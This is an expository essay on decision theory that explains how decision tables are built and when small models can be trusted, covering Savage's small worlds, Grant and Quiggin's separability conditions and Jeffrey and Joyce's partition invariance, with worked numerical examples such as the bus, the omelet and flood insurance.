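# Choosing what to include in a decision model: states, options and relevance

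## What a decision model contains and what it leaves out

Decision theory is the study of how a person, a firm or a government should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means scoring each option's possible results, weighting the scores by how likely the results are, adding them up, and taking the option with the highest total. The rule goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known modern form in 1954. To apply it, somebody first has to draw up a model of the situation, usually a small table. Decision theorists still disagree about which possibilities belong in the table, and about when anyone can trust a calculation that ignores nearly everything about the real situation.

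### The parts of the table

Richard Bradley's chapter *Decision Problems* (2017) gives a small example. Someone has an appointment and can walk or take the bus. If she walks, she will be a little late whatever happens. If she takes the bus, she will be early if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, and she pays for a ticket either way. The numbers in brackets measure how good each result is for her.

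| | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Early, pays for a ticket (3) | Late, pays for a ticket (0) |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket (1) | A little late, no ticket (1) |

The columns are states: mutually exclusive ways the world might be, outside her control, exactly one of which is the true one. The rows are her options, which Savage calls acts. Each cell holds a consequence, meaning whatever the model says results from that option in that state, and the number beside it is the consequence's utility. The expected utility of an option is then

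EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(consequence of the option in that state),

with the sum taken over all the states in the table. For the bus this gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Walking gives 1 for certain, so she should take the bus. The advice depends on the traffic, of course. If p is the probability of heavy traffic, the bus is worth 3(1 − p), which drops below 1 once p passes two-thirds.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, sets a much higher standard than this table meets. He defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", a consequence as anything that may happen to the person, and an act as a function that assigns one consequence to each state. The bus table gives an answer to one decimal place, even though it has no column for a breakdown and no row for a taxi, and "late" could mean ten minutes or an hour.

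### Choices before the calculation

Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states (good, rotten) and three acts, the table has six cells. The best outcome is a six-egg omelet, and the worst is no omelet and five good eggs destroyed.

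Savage then considers complaints that the table leaves out too much. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. The table then needs four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. Or a ruined omelet may lead to another decision, about what to do for breakfast. In that case "break into bowl" covers more than one act, and the table needs a separate row for each plan the cook could follow if the omelet is ruined, such as having toast or taking the family to a restaurant.

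These lists depend on one another. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes on the same omelet, adds the option of ordering pizza and questions about what is in the fridge and whether the roommate is cranky. It points out that adding states or consequences also adds acts, because an act is a function from states to consequences. The number of functions grows quickly. Two states and six consequences allow 6² = 36, and four states allow 6⁴ = 1,296, although the cook can perform only a few of them.

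Each repair is easy, but the procedure has no rule for when to stop making them. Savage describes the extreme case, in which a person would survey every conceivable policy for the rest of his life and choose one now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no one could come close to doing it. He thinks we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

The modeller has to leave things out, and so must decide how finely to describe the consequences. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to spend a year on a boat in the Caribbean. Her first table has two equally likely states, the boat being seaworthy or not. Life on a sound boat has utility 200, life on a storm-damaged one 20, and staying at home 100, so the boat has the higher expected utility, 110 against 100. She then calls the table "hopelessly underspecified", because "life on a boat, no storm damage" is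 worth more to her if she also has enough money for the year. Her objection rests on a rule from the philosopher James Joyce, that a description is too coarse if a person would strictly prefer the consequence with some further circumstance to the same consequence without it. Very few real tables meet this standard. *Decision Problems* gives an example with more at stake, buying health insurance. A table of income and premiums makes the choice look purely financial, but it leaves out that the same income may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, or less to someone too ill to enjoy it.

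A model can also leave out later consequences. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, sets out the choice of whether to accept another slice of chocolate cake with columns for "now" and "future" in place of states. The "now" column lists the pleasure of eating and a pleased host, and the "future" column lists the risk of obesity and ill health. Considering only the first column would favor accepting the cake. Savage gives the example of a man named Jones who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The convertible is fragile, and its advantages outweigh this only if Jones gets the long vacation somewhere warm that he hopes for. He would want neither car if he expected illness in the family to cause a financial emergency, and he would be glad of either if he feared inflation. A decision table would treat each option as leading to a sure outcome, such as "has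 the convertible", even though Jones is uncertain about what will happen afterward. Savage concludes that ordinary models have to treat uncertain prospects as if they were sure consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the states in Savage's theory can be read as all the logically possible ones, those an outside modeller recognises, or those the decision maker herself recognises. The last reading seems best if the theory is meant to describe her own reasoning, and her list of states may well have gaps.

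### Coarsening and omission

A table can leave out information about a situation in two ways. Coarsening combines several possibilities into one state, which loses detail but still places every possibility in some column. Omission leaves a possibility out of every column.

Savage uses eggs again to show how a model can neglect distinctions between states. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states. If one egg is brown and a person cares only about that one, two states are enough, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of the original states. Savage calls models reduced in this way small worlds. He mentions ignoring some states outright as a separate kind of contraction, which may be useful when the person regards them as virtually impossible.

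An investment example from Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Financial Market Equilibrium with Bounded Awareness*, shows how the two can differ. A bond always pays 1. A share pays more than 1 in a boom and nothing in a slump. If it pays 2.5 in the boom and the two states are equally likely, its average payoff is 1.25. An investor who knows all this and has an ordinary dislike of risk will hold some of each.

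Now suppose she cannot tell boom from slump and treats them as a single state. She cannot describe an asset whose payoff differs between the two, so on Guerdjikova and Quiggin's account she buys only bonds. Her beliefs are still correct, because she gives probability 1 to "boom or slump". An investor who has never thought of a slump gives probability 1 to the boom. The share looks better than the bond in every state she can see, so she puts everything into it. If she has overlooked the boom instead, she puts everything into bonds. Guerdjikova and Quiggin observe that omitting a state will generally leave people with wrong probabilities for the events they do consider.

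The same thing happens at the bus stop. Suppose the chance of a strike is really 0.2, light and heavy traffic have a chance of 0.4 each, and waiting for a bus that never comes means losing the appointment, with utility −3. The bus is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and she should walk. If she doesn't consider a strike, its 0.2 is split between light and heavy traffic, which return to 0.5 each, and the bus scores 1.5. She can't find this mistake by checking the traffic figures more carefully.

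Coarsening can also mislead. If she merged light and heavy traffic into one column, "the bus runs", she would need a single utility for catching the bus. The right figure is 1.5, but to get it she must average over light and heavy traffic, which the merged column no longer distinguishes. An error in this figure would at least be in a cell of the table, where she could look for it.

Formally, the states are supposed to exhaust the possibilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) spells out what this assumes, namely a decision maker who can list every state that could occur and who does not contemplate unlisted ones. People are not like that. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take a stylised case from Australian history. A conservationist wants to be rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either release a moth that may eat it or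 go on uprooting it by hand. Her table has two states: the moth eats the cactus or it doesn't. It has no state in which the moth turns on native plants and becomes a pest itself. It also has no row for a targeted chemical treatment, so the omissions are of both kinds, a state and an option. (The real moth, released in the 1920s, did wipe out the cactus. Other animals brought in to control Australian pests did not work out so well.)

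### When does a feature matter?

In everyday terms, a feature is relevant if including it could change the choice, so the bus table can leave out the colour of the bus. *Decision Problems* defines a feature as relevant to a decision if the choice is sensitive to the probabilities or utilities one might reasonably give it. For example, whether to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain but not on the chance of a dust storm on Mars.

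The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives numbers for the umbrella example. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5, and leaving it at home scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Without the rain column, leaving it scores 10 against 5, which changes the better choice, so rain easily passes the test. If both columns are then split by whether there is a storm on Mars, the totals remain 5 and 4 however likely the storm is, because the utilities in the two halves of each column are the same and the probabilities in the two halves of the rain column still add up to 0.6.

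A feature can be important in some larger sense and still make no difference to the choice between the options in a model. Steele and Stefánsson write that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision makers did not consider the climate effect of burning imported coal instead, which now seems one of the best reasons for hydropower. Considering it would not have changed their choice between those two options, because it also favoured the plant.

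The test is less precise than it looks. *Decision Problems* goes on to rank features by how strongly they affect the options' expected values, which is slightly different from whether they can change the choice. A head cold that takes 2 off every cell of the bus table lowers both expected values by 2 but can't change the choice. Features that fail the test individually may also pass it when combined. The bus has an expected value of 1.5, and walking has 1. A nuisance that lowers the bus's value by 0.3 leaves it ahead at 1.2, and so does a second nuisance of the same size on its own. Both together lower it to 0.9, so she should walk.

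A worse difficulty is that finding out whether a feature would change the choice means working out the choice with the feature included, which requires the larger model the test was meant to avoid building. In easy cases, such as the weather on Mars, a glance seems to be enough, but only because we already know something about the larger situation, namely that nothing the walker cares about depends on Martian weather. A rough bound on how much a feature could shift the totals would also be enough, if we had one. The test can't be applied at all to possibilities nobody has thought of. The woman at the bus stop can't ask whether a strike would change her mind if strikes haven't occurred to her.

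Savage could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds. He suspected that the selection is a matter of judgment and experience, though one on which people agree a good deal in practice. Dominitz and Manski (2026) observe in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that abstract theory still gives no guidance on specifying the states. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They explain that too short a list of states makes some options look dominated when they are not, while too long a list retains options that should be discarded. The bond is an example of the first error, because it looks dominated to the investor who has forgotten slumps. Dominitz and Manski earlier advised making the list "realistic", but they now concede that this word is also vague.

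Savage's own test is that a small world is fully satisfactory when its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world, the idealised complete situation. Joyce and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey favour a rule of choice that gives the same verdict however finely the possibilities are divided. Decision analysts, who build such models for clients, add detail as long as it is worth the extra time and money. The economist Ken Binmore, the statistician Glenn Shafer and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer think the theory, at least in its standard form, does not apply to many real decisions. Theorists of limited awareness, including Steele and Stefánsson, ask how a person should reason about possibilities she has not yet thought of. Advocates of robust choice expect the model to be wrong and look for options that do reasonably well anyway. These views differ on whether leaving out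 an option does the same harm as leaving out a state, and on how well people pick out what matters.

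## Savage's test: the small model must agree with the whole situation

Savage used two proverbs to describe how far ahead a person should plan. "Look before you leap" means choosing one policy now that covers everything that might happen. "Cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later problems until later. Savage's theory follows the first proverb, but nobody can plan a whole life that way. He therefore took the second to mean considering only a world small enough that one can look before leaping within it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, interprets Savage as restricting the theory to such worlds.

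To judge whether a small world is a good one, Savage needed something to compare it with. He returned to the idea of a single choice of how to live, which he had rejected as a practical aim and now said he would discuss "tongue in cheek". The grand world is the situation that this choice would have to cover.

### How to cut a small world out of the grand one

In Savage's fuller account, Jones, the man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars, chooses among lottery tickets. Each ticket wins him one of the cars, the money or nothing. A small-world state specifies what every ticket wins, and each of Jones's acts is to accept one of the tickets.

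Savage builds this small world by putting every grand-world state into exactly one group, and each group is one small-world state. For example, the state in which ticket 1 wins the convertible and ticket 2 wins nothing includes futures with and without inflation, and with and without illness in Jones's family. The small world therefore describes the futures more coarsely without omitting any of them.

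The small-world consequences are the prizes. Each prize is an act in the grand world, since what Jones gets out of owning a convertible, for example, depends on what else happens to him. A small-world act assigns one prize to each small-world state. In a particular grand-world state, the act gives him the prize assigned to the small-world state that contains it, and the act is worth whatever that prize is worth to him in that exact grand-world state. His preferences in the grand world therefore determine his preferences among the small-world acts.

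Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, illustrates this with Shafer's version of the omelet problem. The cook's guest can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old, and an omelet made only from such eggs is a "Nero Wolfe" omelet. Savage's table lists "six-egg omelet" as a single consequence. In the finer table, that entry becomes a Nero Wolfe omelet if the eggs are fresh and an ordinary one if they are stale, so it is really an act whose result depends on freshness.

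Cash prizes are more complicated because, strictly speaking, each is a set of further options. A thousand dollars, for example, lets Jones choose among many purchases. As a first attempt, Savage proposed representing the set by its best member.

### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage's theory rests on seven postulates about preferences. If a person satisfies them, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, and her preferences determine exactly one set of probabilities and a utility that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. In a small world with a finite number of consequences, four of the postulates can fail, while the other three hold automatically because the preferences come from a grand world that satisfies them.

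One of the four requires that learning a small-world event never changes how the person ranks the consequences. Savage's example is a person going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. If owning the suit and owning the racket count as consequences, she may prefer the suit and then switch to the racket when she learns that the picnic won't be near water. Savage's remedy is to describe the consequences more fully, for example as a refreshing swim with friends, or as sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

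Another postulate requires that the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. The remaining two require that the person prefers at least one consequence to another, and that she can divide the world into events as improbable as she likes. A modeller can usually meet the last requirement by adding a long series of coin tosses to the states. Savage thought that almost any small world was contained in a somewhat larger one that satisfied all the postulates.

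A small world that satisfies them is a pseudo-microcosm. To be a microcosm, it must also give each event the same probability as the grand world does, and each consequence a utility equal to its expected value in the grand world. Savage needed to know how far a pseudo-microcosm could fall short of this, and he found an exact expression for its probabilities.

### The probabilities that fit small-world choices

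Let P be the person's probability in the grand world and E the expected value calculated with it. Take two small-world consequences, g and h, where h is better on average. In Jones's case g could be nothing and h the convertible. Now consider a ticket that gives him h if some event B happens and g if it doesn't. Its value is

E(ticket) = P(B) × E(h | B) + P(not B) × E(g | not B),

where E(h | B) is the average value of h in the states where B happens. The value of getting g for certain splits in the same way, into a part from B and a part from not-B. Subtracting it from the value of the ticket removes the not-B part and leaves

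E(ticket) = E(g) + P(B) × E(h − g | B).

So the ticket is worth as much as g, plus the chance of B times the average advantage of h over g when B happens. Savage then defines

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

which turns the value of the ticket into E(g) + Q(B) × E(h − g). This is what an expected-utility calculation would give if B had probability Q(B), and if g and h had utilities E(g) and E(h).

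Q behaves like a probability. It is never negative, because the postulate behind the picnic example prevents h from being worse than g on any event that matters. It equals 1 for the event that covers every state, and it is additive over mutually exclusive events. The person would rather win h on B than on another event C exactly when Q(B) is larger than Q(C). Under the postulates, only one probability fits her small-world choices, so Q must be that probability, and every pair of prizes must give the same Q.

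To find the utilities, suppose an act gives prize k₁ on event B₁, k₂ on B₂ and so on. Its value is E(g) plus the sum of P(Bᵢ) × E(kᵢ − g | Bᵢ). Because every pair of prizes gives the same Q, each term in the sum equals Q(Bᵢ) × E(kᵢ − g), and the total simplifies to the sum of Q(Bᵢ) × E(kᵢ). The right utility for each prize is therefore its average value in the grand world, which Savage found somewhat surprising. So a pseudo-microcosm can fail his test only because of its probabilities, not its utilities.

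The probabilities pass if Q(B) = P(B) for every event, which requires

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

for every pair of prizes and every event B that has some chance of happening. In other words, the average advantage of one prize over another has to stay the same whichever small-world event occurs.

### What happens when Q and P differ

Suppose B, the event that Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm, has probability 0.5. The convertible is worth 3 more to him than nothing if he gets the vacation and 1 more if he doesn't, so its average value is 2. Then Q(B) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

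An uncle now promises to give Jones the convertible if the vacation comes through. The promise is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Using Q with the average utility gives the same figure, 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. But if Jones multiplies the true probability of the vacation by the average value of the car, he gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, and would wrongly turn the promise down for something worth 1.2 whatever happens. Both numbers are correct, but the average is taken over all states, while the uncle delivers the car only in the states where it is worth the most.

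The same difference makes it hard to infer Jones's beliefs from his choices. He would be indifferent between the uncle's promise and a spin of a wheel that wins him the convertible with probability 0.75. An observer who assumed that the car was always worth the same to him would conclude that he was 75 percent sure of his vacation. Drechsler describes two ways of finding small-world probabilities. One is to add up the probabilities of the finer states, so that if "good and fresh" and "good and stale" each have probability 1/6, a good egg has probability 1/3. The other is to work back from preferences among small-world acts, as the observer does, and it may give a different answer.

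Jones doesn't need to know any of this if he consults his own preferences, because they already reflect how the vacation affects the car's value. The risk comes when he or an adviser builds a table from separate pieces, such as a probability from his employer's records and a utility based on how much he likes convertibles in general.

If Jones could win the prize that is always worth 1.2 to him, he would not care whether he bet on the vacation or against it, because each bet would be worth 0.6. If the prize were the convertible, he would much rather bet on the vacation, because that bet is worth 1.5 to him and the opposite bet is worth 0.5. His choice of event depends on the prize, so a small world that offers both prizes violates one of the postulates and isn't even a pseudo-microcosm.

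In Savage's own example, the small world satisfies the postulates, but its probabilities can still be wrong. The grand-world states are the points (x, y) of a unit square, all equally likely. The small-world states specify x but not y, so each is a vertical line. The prizes are zero and some multiples of a fixed positive function h(x, y). Their ranking is therefore the same at every point, and the choice of prize doesn't affect which event a person prefers to bet on. The small-world probability weights each vertical line by the average of h along it, divided by the average of h over the whole square. It agrees with the true probability only if h has the same average on every line, and Savage remarks that it typically won't.

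For example, let h(x, y) = x + y. The average along a line is x + ½ and the average over the square is 1. The right half of the square has a true probability of 0.5, but adding up the weights from x = ½ to x = 1 gives it 0.625. No choice among the available prizes would reveal the discrepancy.

### Whether anyone can apply the test

Savage called the condition unsatisfactory because checking that E(h − g | B) = E(h − g) requires knowing what the prizes are worth in the grand world, which the small world was meant to avoid working out. He found it somewhat reassuring that prizes with the same value in every grand-world state satisfy the condition automatically. Two such prizes with different values are enough, because once the postulates hold, every pair of prizes must give the same Q. But a prize worth the same in every state is itself a grand-world idea, and after a conversation with Francesco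 Brambilla, Savage conceded that using it means taking the grand world quite seriously. Even a thousand dollars is not such a prize, since Jones would value it more in a financial emergency.

Savage was most confident that the condition holds for lotteries. When someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the prizes, so the value of a car is independent of the draw. He could not formally explain the source of this confidence, and he wished for a simple way to describe independence in terms of a person's preferences. The danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm that isn't a microcosm seemed "remote" to him, but he considered the lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution".

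He gives no argument for "remote" beyond examples like the lottery. The description seems right for games of chance, where people design the draw to have nothing to do with the players' lives. It is much less convincing for health insurance, which pays out when someone is ill and may therefore value money differently. The events that decide how career choices and investments turn out also affect the rest of a person's life. Borhani and Green (2016) report in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice* that Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that his section on small worlds reflected his awareness of problems with assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

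Critics also object to the standard itself. Drechsler repeats Shafer's complaint that nobody can check whether small-world probabilities agree with those of the grand world. She adds that every model, including one of the grand world, leaves something out, and that any aspect of the world could matter to some decision. The grand world is therefore a poor guide to what belongs in a table, but we can still use it to explain why a table misled someone. In the case of Jones and his uncle, a few facts about the larger situation were enough to explain the mistake.

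*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) objects that Savage retreated to an ideal in which considering more can never change the choice. It treats such changes as "a fact of life" and recommends starting with a small world and enlarging it over time. The objection is a fair criticism of Savage's ideal, but he did not think that every small world met that ideal, and his formula for Q describes how one can fall short. Enlarging the model is sensible advice, but it leaves open what to add and when to stop.

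The difficulty also affects theories other than expected utility. Some advocates of conviction narrative theory, a rival account of how people decide, fault probabilistic theories for failing to handle grand-world problems. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, replies that this is a double standard, because they judge their own theory by how it handles small-world problems.

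### Consequences that would need a miracle

Savage's idea of a prize with the same value in every state is related to another assumption he needs to derive utilities. He assumes that every consequence has a constant act, meaning an act that produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that the cook would then have to consider an act that gives him a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. He can perhaps imagine such an act, but the theory also requires him to rank it alongside his real options.

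Replacing the omelet with a sum of money of equal value would avoid the miracle. Gaifman and Liu reject this, because a main attraction of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money and goods. In a later paper, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, they prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the person is not indifferent between them and each act has finitely many possible outcomes. They argue that real decisions never need more than this.

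The proof first uses the two constant acts as prizes. Comparing bets for the better prize on different events gives the person's probabilities, as in Savage's own derivation. To find the utility of another consequence, such as the six-egg omelet, the person considers it only in states where it can happen, so no offer combines the omelet with a rotten egg. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8, and the two constant acts have utilities 0 and 1. The cook compares two offers. One gives him the omelet if the egg is good and the worse prize otherwise. The other gives him the better prize on some part of the event that the egg is good, and the worse prize otherwise. If he is indifferent when that part has probability 0.2, the omelet's utility is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

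This removes a strange assumption but doesn't solve the problem of Q and P. "Nothing" and "the convertible" can serve as the two constant acts in Jones's small world, since each gives him the same item in every state and he always prefers the car. The construction then gives his vacation a probability of 0.75. It would give 0.5 only if the two prizes differed in value by the same amount with and without the vacation, and the construction can't establish that from his choices among small-world acts.

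*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* makes the related objection that Savage counts every assignment of consequences to states as an act, so a person has to rank acts she thinks impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. Gaifman and Liu's version only partly meets this objection. It needs far fewer constant acts, but it still lets a person combine any two acts by following one if an event happens and the other if it doesn't.

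### When the rest of the situation can be left out

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which someone can ignore part of a situation and still choose correctly. They describe the world with statements that are true or false. Some depend on nature, such as whether a force-five hurricane hits Galveston. Others depend on the person's own choices, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She has thought of only some of these statements. Grant and Quiggin ask when her best choice among the options she has considered would also be part of the best overall plan.

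Their first condition is about utility. Let u₁ be the utility of the part she considers and u₂ the utility of the part she ignores. Utility is multiplicatively separable if the total is

u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

for some constant k, with 1 + k × u₁ and 1 + k × u₂ always positive. If k is zero, the two parts simply add up. If it isn't, events in the ignored part can raise or lower the stakes in the considered part, but they can't reverse them, because the number that multiplies u₁ is 1 + k × u₂, which is positive. Someone choosing between the bathing suit and the racket without considering where the picnic will be fails this condition, since the location reverses her preference.

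The second condition is belief independence. The events she considers must be probabilistically independent of the events she ignores.

The proof is short. If k is zero, total expected utility is a sum of two separate terms, so she can maximise one without thinking about the other, and she doesn't even need independence. If k is not zero, the formula for u rearranges into

1 + k × u = (1 + k × u₁) × (1 + k × u₂).

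Independence makes the expected value of this product equal to the product of the two expected values, both of which are positive. When k is positive, she wants the product to be as large as possible, so she should maximize each factor. When k is negative, she wants the product to be as small as possible, and she makes the first factor small by making the expected value of u₁ large. Either way, the best choice in the part she considers doesn't depend on what happens in the part she ignores.

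Constant absolute risk aversion is an important special case. It means that a person's attitude to a gamble for given sums of money doesn't depend on how rich she is. Her utility for an amount c is 1 − exp(−αc), where α measures her dislike of risk. If the money from the two parts of her life adds up, exp(−αc) for the total is the product of its values for the two parts, so utility is multiplicatively separable with k = −1.

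A numerical version of the flood insurance example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose she wants to keep exp(−αc) low, and it equals 1 if she loses nothing and doubles with each unit of money she loses. A flood has probability 0.25 and would cost her 2 units. Full insurance costs 1 unit. With insurance, exp(−αc) is 2. Without it, the average is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75, so she shouldn't insure.

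She has not considered that she might lose her job, which also has probability 0.25 and would also cost 2 units. If the job loss is independent of the flood, it multiplies both averages by 1.75, giving 3.5 with insurance and about 3.06 without, so she should still not insure. But suppose her employer is on the same coast and closes exactly when there is a flood. The average is then 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 with insurance and 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.75 without. Now she should insure, although her figures for the flood, the damage and the premium were all correct.

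The same thing can happen to someone with no dislike of risk. Investment X yields 4 in one state and 1 in another, and investment Y yields 2 in both. The states are equally likely, so X is better in the small model, with an expected value of 2.5 against 2 for Y. But the investor has ignored a factor that multiplies the value of her return by 1 in the first state and by 4 in the second, perhaps because she will be out of work in the second and need the money more. In the larger model Y is better, because X is worth 0.5 × 4 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 4 and Y is worth 0.5 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 5.

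Utility is multiplicatively separable here too, and the failure occurs only because the ignored factor depends on the state. If the factor were equally likely to be 1 or 4 in each state, it would multiply both averages by 2.5, and X would stay ahead, 6.25 to 5.

Savage's Q corrects the mistake. The factor averages 2.5, so the first state gets a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 2.5 = 0.2 and the second gets 0.8. X then scores 1.6 and Y scores 2. But only someone who knows about the factor, or whose preferences already reflect it, can arrive at these probabilities. If the investor has never considered that she might lose her job, her preferences among the investments will still imply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

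Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, show that when gambles in different small worlds are not independent, Savage's axioms lead to a nonlinear rule within each small world rather than to maximising expected utility. Special cases of this rule include a model in which people care about elation and disappointment, and one that trades off a gamble's average against its variance. Someone who appears to break the rules of expected utility in a small problem may therefore be following them in a larger one.

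Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and the examples support that description. They also apply the conditions to a person who becomes aware of more statements over time. If the conditions hold at each stage, she will never find that an earlier choice was wrong given the information she had at the time. Making her aware of more possibilities would then only make deciding more work, but if the conditions fail, it may improve her choice. The unconsidered options in their model are further decisions she could combine with any of the options she has listed. The taxi missing from the bus table is different because it is an alternative to walking and the bus.

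Their model also gives each listed state its correct total probability. "Flood" covers floods with and without the loss of her job, so no state is missing, even though the table omits what losing the job would do to her. Leaving out a state entirely, such as the bus strike, requires a different condition, and Savage's sure-thing principle supplies one. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage's formal version implies that if two acts have the same consequences in some set of states, those consequences can't affect the choice between the acts, so the modeller can leave those states out.

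When the options differ in the missing states, the size of the error depends on how probable those states are and how much the options differ in them. At the bus stop, the 0.8 chance of no strike contributes 0.4 in favour of the bus, and the 0.2 chance of a strike contributes 0.8 in favour of walking. A low probability doesn't always make a state safe to leave out. If missing the appointment had a utility of −99 instead of −3, walking would be the better choice even if the probability of a strike were only 0.01.

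## Jeffrey and Joyce: the level of detail should not matter

Jones misjudged his uncle's promise because he gave the convertible the same utility, 2, wherever it appeared. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigned utilities to whole situations instead of prizes. "The convertible and the vacation" and "the convertible and no vacation" then have separate utilities, so Jones can use his true probability of a vacation without needing Savage's Q.

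Jeffrey also let the probability of a state depend on the option. His formula for the value of an option A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S),

where P(S | A) is the probability of state S given that the person takes A, and V(A and S) is the value to her of taking A when S is the case. The sum covers all the states.

### Why splitting a state changes nothing

Imagine a list of possibilities so detailed that each one, w, settles everything the person cares about and has a definite utility u(w). The value of A is then the average

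V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w).

Now group these possibilities into states in any way at all. The value of a cell in the table is the average over the possibilities inside it:

V(A and S) = Σ P(w | A and S) × u(w), summing over the w in S.

Jeffrey's formula multiplies this by P(S | A). For every w in S, the ordinary rules of probability give P(S | A) × P(w | A and S) = P(w | A), so the cell contributes the sum of P(w | A) × u(w) over the possibilities in S. Each possibility belongs to exactly one state, so adding up the cells gives V(A) again, however coarse or fine the states are.

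At the bus stop, the bus scores 1.5 whether the table has one column for "the bus runs" or two, for light and heavy traffic. Splitting the light-traffic column by whether the driver is cheerful would leave the score at 1.5, even if she enjoys a cheerful driver, because the 3 in the light-traffic cell was already an average over drivers.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that every reasonable theory of choice must have this property, which is called partition invariance. Savage's formula is sure to be right only when the outcomes are described in enough detail to settle everything the person cares about. Nobody faces decisions in that form, so Joyce thinks only a partition-invariant theory can apply to the small-world decisions people do face.

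On Joyce's view, a choice in a small world is justified if the person would keep it after refining the description all the way to the grand world. This test demands less than Savage's, though it looks as impractical, because she doesn't have to carry out the refinement. If the number in each cell is her own best estimate of the average over everything the cell covers, the proof shows that splitting the cells would not change her choice.

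*Defeasible Decisions* treats it as normal for people to change their minds when they think further, and it accepts an odd consequence of this. A person may commit to one act when more deliberation would have favoured another, and taking both would lose her money whatever happened. The paper regards this as harmless because nobody who had committed to the first act would go on to take the second. I think the disagreement with Joyce is smaller than it looks and depends on what "refinement" means.

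If she only splits columns, using probabilities and values she already has, her totals stay the same. If she thinks harder and notices a consideration that her cell values did not reflect, the totals can and should change.

A drawback of Jeffrey's approach is that several sets of probabilities usually fit a person's preferences equally well, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. Savage could work out a single set, even if it was sometimes the wrong one. Suppose one person considers two pieces of news equally likely and gives the good news value 1 and the bad news value −1. Another gives the good news probability 0.75 and value 1, and the bad news probability 0.25 and value −3. The average value is 0 for both people, and with matching changes to their other probabilities and values, they rank every possible piece of news in the same order. We therefore can't tell from their preferences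 which of them thinks the good news is more likely than not.

Joyce doesn't think this is a reason to go back to Savage. He argues that rival theories get unique probabilities only by making implausible assumptions about what people can compare. Savage, for example, assumes they can compare acts that have an equally good outcome in every state. Joyce would instead impose conditions directly on how confident a person is in one thing compared with another. He shows that, with suitable conditions on both confidence and preference, only one set of probabilities fits.

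### States that depend on the choice

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 10 to him and studying costs 1.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the bad argument one could draw from this table: studying is wasted effort whether the student is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. With a fixed probability p of passing, studying scores 10p − 1 and not studying scores 10p, so not studying scores 1 more whatever p is.

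The mistake is to use one probability for both rows. Suppose his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7 for studying and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 for not studying.

Savage knew about this problem and required states to be independent of the acts. The student can meet this requirement by choosing different states. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that he would pass either way, a 0.5 chance that he would pass only if he studied, and a 0.2 chance that he would fail either way. These probabilities are the same for both options. Studying scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not studying scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. Savage's formula now ranks studying higher, as Jeffrey's does. With pass and fail as the states, it ranked not studying higher, even though both lists of states cover every possibility.

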